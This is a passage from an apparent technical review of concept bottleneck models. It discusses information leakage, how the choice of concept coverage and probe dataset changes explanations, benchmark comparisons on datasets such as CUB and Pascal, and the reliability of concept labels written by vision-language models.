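Saralajew and colleagues took a more direct approach on CUB, using linear classifiers to predict the species from either a CEM's vectors or its scores. The gap in accuracy between the two classifiers is much wider when the CEM learns from the workers' answers than when it learns from the species lists.

| Information used | CEM trained on workers' answers | CEM trained on species lists |
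|---|---|---|
| The full CEM | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Its concept vectors | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Its concept scores | 52.2% | 69.7% |
| Its scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 38.8% | 69.5% |

The CEM's accuracy in the middle column has three parts. About 15 points depend on information in the vectors but not in the scores a user sees. Another 13 points depend on the exact values of the scores and disappear when the scores are rounded. The remaining 38.8% is close to the 37.5% from the workers' answers alone.

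Rounding the scores removes almost no information when the labels come from the species lists, because the yes-or-no values already identify the species. Rounding can also leave extra information in the scores when the labels come from the workers' answers. An ordinary CBM trained on those answers identified 58.2% of the birds, and 52.1% after its scores were rounded, though the workers' mistakes may explain part of the accuracy that remained.

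### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's case for benign leakage is strongest when coverage is low, as in an experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, classified species with 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled values to the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

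Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information makes up for what the concept labels lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model's output that a correction replaces. A user can then correct "black wing" without erasing anything else the model needs.

Some leaky models fail this test and barely respond to corrections. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for task errors that remain after every concept is set to its true value. With a strong penalty, the hybrid CBM responded well to corrections and used the concepts much as the non-leaky CBM did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights. Two non-leaky CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky CBM.

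Almudévar and colleagues disagree, because ordinary CBM training trains each score to predict its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. A score could even encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly, so replacing it would change much more than the concept. This objection is strongest for models that mix extra information into the concept scores. It is weaker for the hybrid CBM, which keeps that information in separate values that a correction doesn't change.

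Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same concepts can't explain any more. This is persuasive when the concepts account for much of the task. It is much weaker for PartImageNet, where a model could explain both a fox and a wolf as "quadruped head, quadruped body". That would be true of both, but a user couldn't learn from it why the model chose one animal over the other.

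### One network, two probe datasets

Coverage also affects methods that explain an existing network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two probe datasets to explain one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are subsets of BRODEN and have labels for objects and their parts.

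They first fitted a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the true concept labels, with a penalty that favours short explanations. The concepts with the largest weights often had little in common:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
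| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

A second method, NetDissect, names individual units of the network after the concepts that activate them most. Of 123 units, 60 had very different names depending on which of the two datasets was used. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The researchers also fitted a CAV for each of 32 concepts on each dataset and compared each concept's two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was only about 0.08, although the CAVs detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Some of this difference may be random variation between fits, which one could measure by fitting two CAVs for the same concept on separate halves of one dataset.

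The network was the same throughout, so the disagreement must come from the probe data and the fitting. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences in how common the concepts are. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large concept-labelled datasets exist.

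### Concepts that are harder than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because there is a bathtub" suggests that the network recognises bathtubs and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts were harder to learn than the scenes. The median normalised average precision was 7.6% for BRODEN's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The gap was wider on CUB, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

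Bathrooms scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five main concepts in one method's explanation of them: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of the ten scenes examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself.

This makes the explanations doubtful but does not prove them wrong. The scene scores come from a network trained to recognise scenes, whereas the concept scores come from linear classifiers fitted to an existing network's features. A low score for "bathtub" may partly reflect small objects or too few labelled examples. Even so, a tester should be suspicious of an explanation that relies on concepts nobody can reliably detect in the network.

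Adding concepts widens coverage but also makes an explanation harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts they saw in photographs. With a list of 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and typically spent 17 seconds on a photograph. With 32 concepts, they found 56.8% and spent 46 seconds. When choosing between shorter and more accurate explanations, 82% preferred those with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Only 6% preferred 64, which is still fewer than the 112 concepts in the usual version of CUB.

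### Which rankings carry over

The benchmark by Alshami and colleagues shows how much the choice of dataset can affect a comparison of models. The ordinary CBM had the lowest task accuracy of the six models on CUB, but it beat all three yes-or-no models on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. The two versions of SCBM tied on CUB but were 18 points apart on Pascal-Part.

Yes-or-no concept values reduce accuracy on datasets with lower label coverage than CUB, which has a separate concept list for each species. A tester who used only CUB would conclude that these values do not reduce accuracy.

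Larger differences between designs were more stable across datasets. Alshami and colleagues removed the concepts one by one, starting with the most useful, and averaged the task accuracy across the removals. The CEM averaged 42% to 50% on the three datasets, while no other model exceeded 19% on any of them. The CEM evidently spreads the information it uses over many concepts, regardless of what the images show.

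Evidence on whether model rankings carry over from synthetic data to photographs comes from studies designed for other purposes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports results for six models on one synthetic dataset and on CUB. On the synthetic data, task accuracies were all between 58.1% and 59.6%, and most varied by about six points between runs, so those results can't be used to rank the models. On CUB, accuracies ranged from 67.3% to 72.4% and varied by less than one point between runs. Rankings changed between sets of photographs. The amortised SCBM was second on CUB and CIFAR-10 but fourth of five on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

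### Labels written by machines

Because labelling concepts by hand takes so much work, many recent models use labels produced by other models. Typically, a language model generates concepts for each class, and a vision-language model scores how well each concept fits each image. Coverage is then limited mainly by what the two models can describe and recognise. But *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that labels derived from CLIP are only as reliable as CLIP.

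*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports how closely machine-generated labels match the recorded ones in three datasets. Precision is the share of the machine's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the recorded labels that the machine finds.

| Labelling model | 3dshapes (precision, recall) | CelebA (precision, recall) | CUB (precision, recall) |
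|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The results for 3dshapes are the easiest to interpret because its recorded labels contain no errors. They are also the worst, even though the concepts are simple colours and shapes, probably because the rendered images look unlike the photographs the labelling models were trained on. Some of the disagreements on CelebA must come from errors in CelebA's own labels. Grounding DINO's figures on CUB seem almost too high. If they were measured against the usual lists of concepts for each species, which CUB's own workers matched on only 82% of values, the model was probably relying on more than what each photograph shows.

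These labelling models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Current vision-language models probably make fewer errors, but using them to label a large training set costs more.

The same study trained five concept models and measured their leakage. It sorted the concepts from weakest to strongest correlation with the task label, then trained two classifiers on the first concept, then on the first two, and so on. One classifier received the true concept labels and the other the model's outputs. Leakage is the average advantage of the model's outputs over the true labels, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

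| Model | Source of its concept labels | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | the dataset | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Simple CBM | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Of the five models, VLG-CBM leaked least on the synthetic images (3dshapes) and second most on the faces (CelebA). The rank correlation between the two datasets is −0.6, so models that leaked more on one tended to leak less on the other. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the tasks also differ, since the models had to find a red pill-shaped object in 3dshapes and predict "male" in CelebA. VLG-CBM's low leakage on 3dshapes also doesn't count in its favor, because its task predictions there were close to guessing, which suggests that its concept outputs contained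 little information of any kind.

High task accuracy does not show that machine-written labels are good. On CelebA, all five models had a task F1 of at least 0.95 despite poor agreement in the labels. On 3dshapes, LF-CBM reached 0.96 with CLIP labels that were mostly wrong. Published versions of these models often use far longer concept lists, sometimes with thousands of entries, and get better task accuracy on CUB. The study suggests that a long list can carry more information about the task even if its concepts mean nothing. An apparent gain in coverage may therefore just be more leakage.

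A small number of human labels can help. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) start with a few images on which an expert has labelled every concept, then extend those labels to the rest using a vision-language model's measure of similarity between images. Their method predicted concepts more accurately than models guided only by a vision-language model, even when the expert had labelled 1% of the data. For the usual CUB training set, 1% is about 48 photographs, or 5,400 concept labels.

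If one vision-language model labelled both the training and test images, a concept model could score well by reproducing the vision-language model's mistakes. To measure concept accuracy, a tester needs separate labels from people or from the program that drew the images.
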